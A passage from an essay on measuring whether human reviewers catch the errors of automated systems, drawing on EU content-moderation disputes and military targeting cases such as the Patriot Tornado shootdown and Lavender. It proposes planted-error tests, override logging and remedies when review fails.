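HateAid's disputes show the effect of selection even more clearly. It took 50 cases to four dispute bodies, and lawyers had picked them because they considered the content illegal. Of the 25 cases that received a decision, the bodies confirmed in 20 that the content was illegal. The other 25, including all eleven sent to a Maltese body, had no decision after at least 90 days, so an auditor who relied on reversals alone could wait a long time for data.

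Reversals are more useful for deciding where to look. The Slovak group digiQ won 84 per cent of its disputes, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. That is a good reason to plant errors in the Slovak queue. For each reversal, the auditor should find out whether a person made the original decision. If nobody had reviewed the post, the reversal is evidence about the software or the lack of a reviewer, not about how well reviewers work.

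### Testing crews together with their weapons

An armed force cannot plant a friendly aircraft in a real missile attack, so it has to measure its operators in simulators and exercises. It should test the crew and the system together. The radar may pass its tests and the crew may know its procedures, but the two can still fail together if the screen shows an aircraft as a missile and the procedures require the crew to trust the screen. That is roughly what happened when a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

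Suppose testers play recorded radar tracks of 100 friendly aircraft and 100 enemy missiles through the crew's usual consoles. Acting alone, the system would fire at 20 of the aircraft. With the crew in charge it fires at eight, so the crew has caught 12 of the 20 errors. But the crew also holds fire on six missiles that the system would have destroyed. Whether the crew improves the defence depends on how many people those six missiles would have killed. Testers who counted only the aircraft saved would overlook those deaths.

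The sample is also small. With 12 catches out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. Even a crew that catches all 30 errors in an exercise could, at the same level of confidence, still be missing almost one in ten errors in general.

Crews also tend to perform better in exercises than in real operations, because everyone is awake and expects something to happen. A more realistic test would put the error after hours of quiet, during a large raid, or just after a transponder or radio link has failed. It should also sometimes give the crew a misleading briefing. An exercise with a calm, neutral crew might never have exposed the mistake the *Vincennes* crew made.

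For planned strikes, testers can give officers as many target files as they would handle on a busy day, including old files with known faults, such as a building that has since become a clinic. One officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender suggested. If officers have only that long, the test would show what they can catch in that time.

In real operations, the armed force should log what the sensors detected, what the screen displayed, when the operator opened the supporting evidence, and what the operator decided. The log must include rejected targets, or nobody can calculate an override rate. If a program is wrong about one target in ten and operators reject one in a hundred, they catch at most a tenth of its errors. Investigators can also use logs to correct people's memories, as they did with the data tapes from the *Vincennes*.

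Investigators usually examine only attacks that went visibly wrong. They would learn more if they also studied near misses and a random sample of attacks that seemed to go well. After an accident, they could show the recorded data to ten other crews who don't know the outcome. If eight of them also decide to fire, replacing the original operator will not solve the problem.

### What outsiders cannot check

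People outside an armed force can rarely run these checks. They usually don't know how often a targeting program is wrong, how many of its proposals officers reject, how long each approval takes or how crews perform in tests. Without the error rate and the override rate, they can't calculate the upper limit on the catch rate. They have to rely on leaks, official denials and the occasional published investigation, as with Lavender.

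Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a list of the errors that crews tend to miss. But a military could publish less sensitive facts, such as whether it tested operators with the system, how many trials it ran and whether the crew met the standard set beforehand. It could also let cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command see the full results, though the public would still have to trust those inspectors.

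Platforms have less excuse for withholding the material that outside reviewers need. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but platforms gave it enough material to decide fewer than 150. Its chief executive said that platforms often blame "operational limitations", according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*. He left it to regulators to decide whether the failures amount to systemic non-compliance.

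### What to do when review fails the test

The remedy depends on why the reviewers missed the errors. If they lacked time or information, the organisation can give them more and test them again. Suppose moderators catch 10 of 100 planted errors when they spend ten seconds on each post, and 60 when they spend a minute. A platform that cannot hire six times as many moderators can send its current ones a sixth as many posts, choosing those with the least certain classifications.

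Giving the reviewer more time may be impossible, as when an operator faces a fast missile. The organisation then has to have a person decide at another point, such as when setting the gun's limits beforehand, and test that decision too. A commander who approves the default settings every time without looking at the air traffic provides no more of a check than an operator who approves every shot.

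Reviewers sometimes do well with most cases but badly with one kind. Moderators might catch errors in German but miss them in Slovak, or officers might identify radars reliably but not people. The organisation can then bar the machine from being used on Slovak posts or human targets until the reviewers pass a test on them.

An organisation might also drop the reviewer and fully automate the decision. This can be right if the machine is accurate enough and nobody is owed a human decision, but the organisation must disclose the automation and provide any safeguards the law requires for it. Keeping a reviewer who does no real checking, in order to avoid those duties, is the worst choice because it costs money and misleads the people affected.

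If the machine isn't safe alone and no arrangement of reviewers makes it safe, the only option left is to stop using it. Green would apply this test before launch. Stopping later is harder because the organisation may by then have dismissed the people who used to do its work. An army that gives up a targeting program, for example, may have to attack fewer targets.
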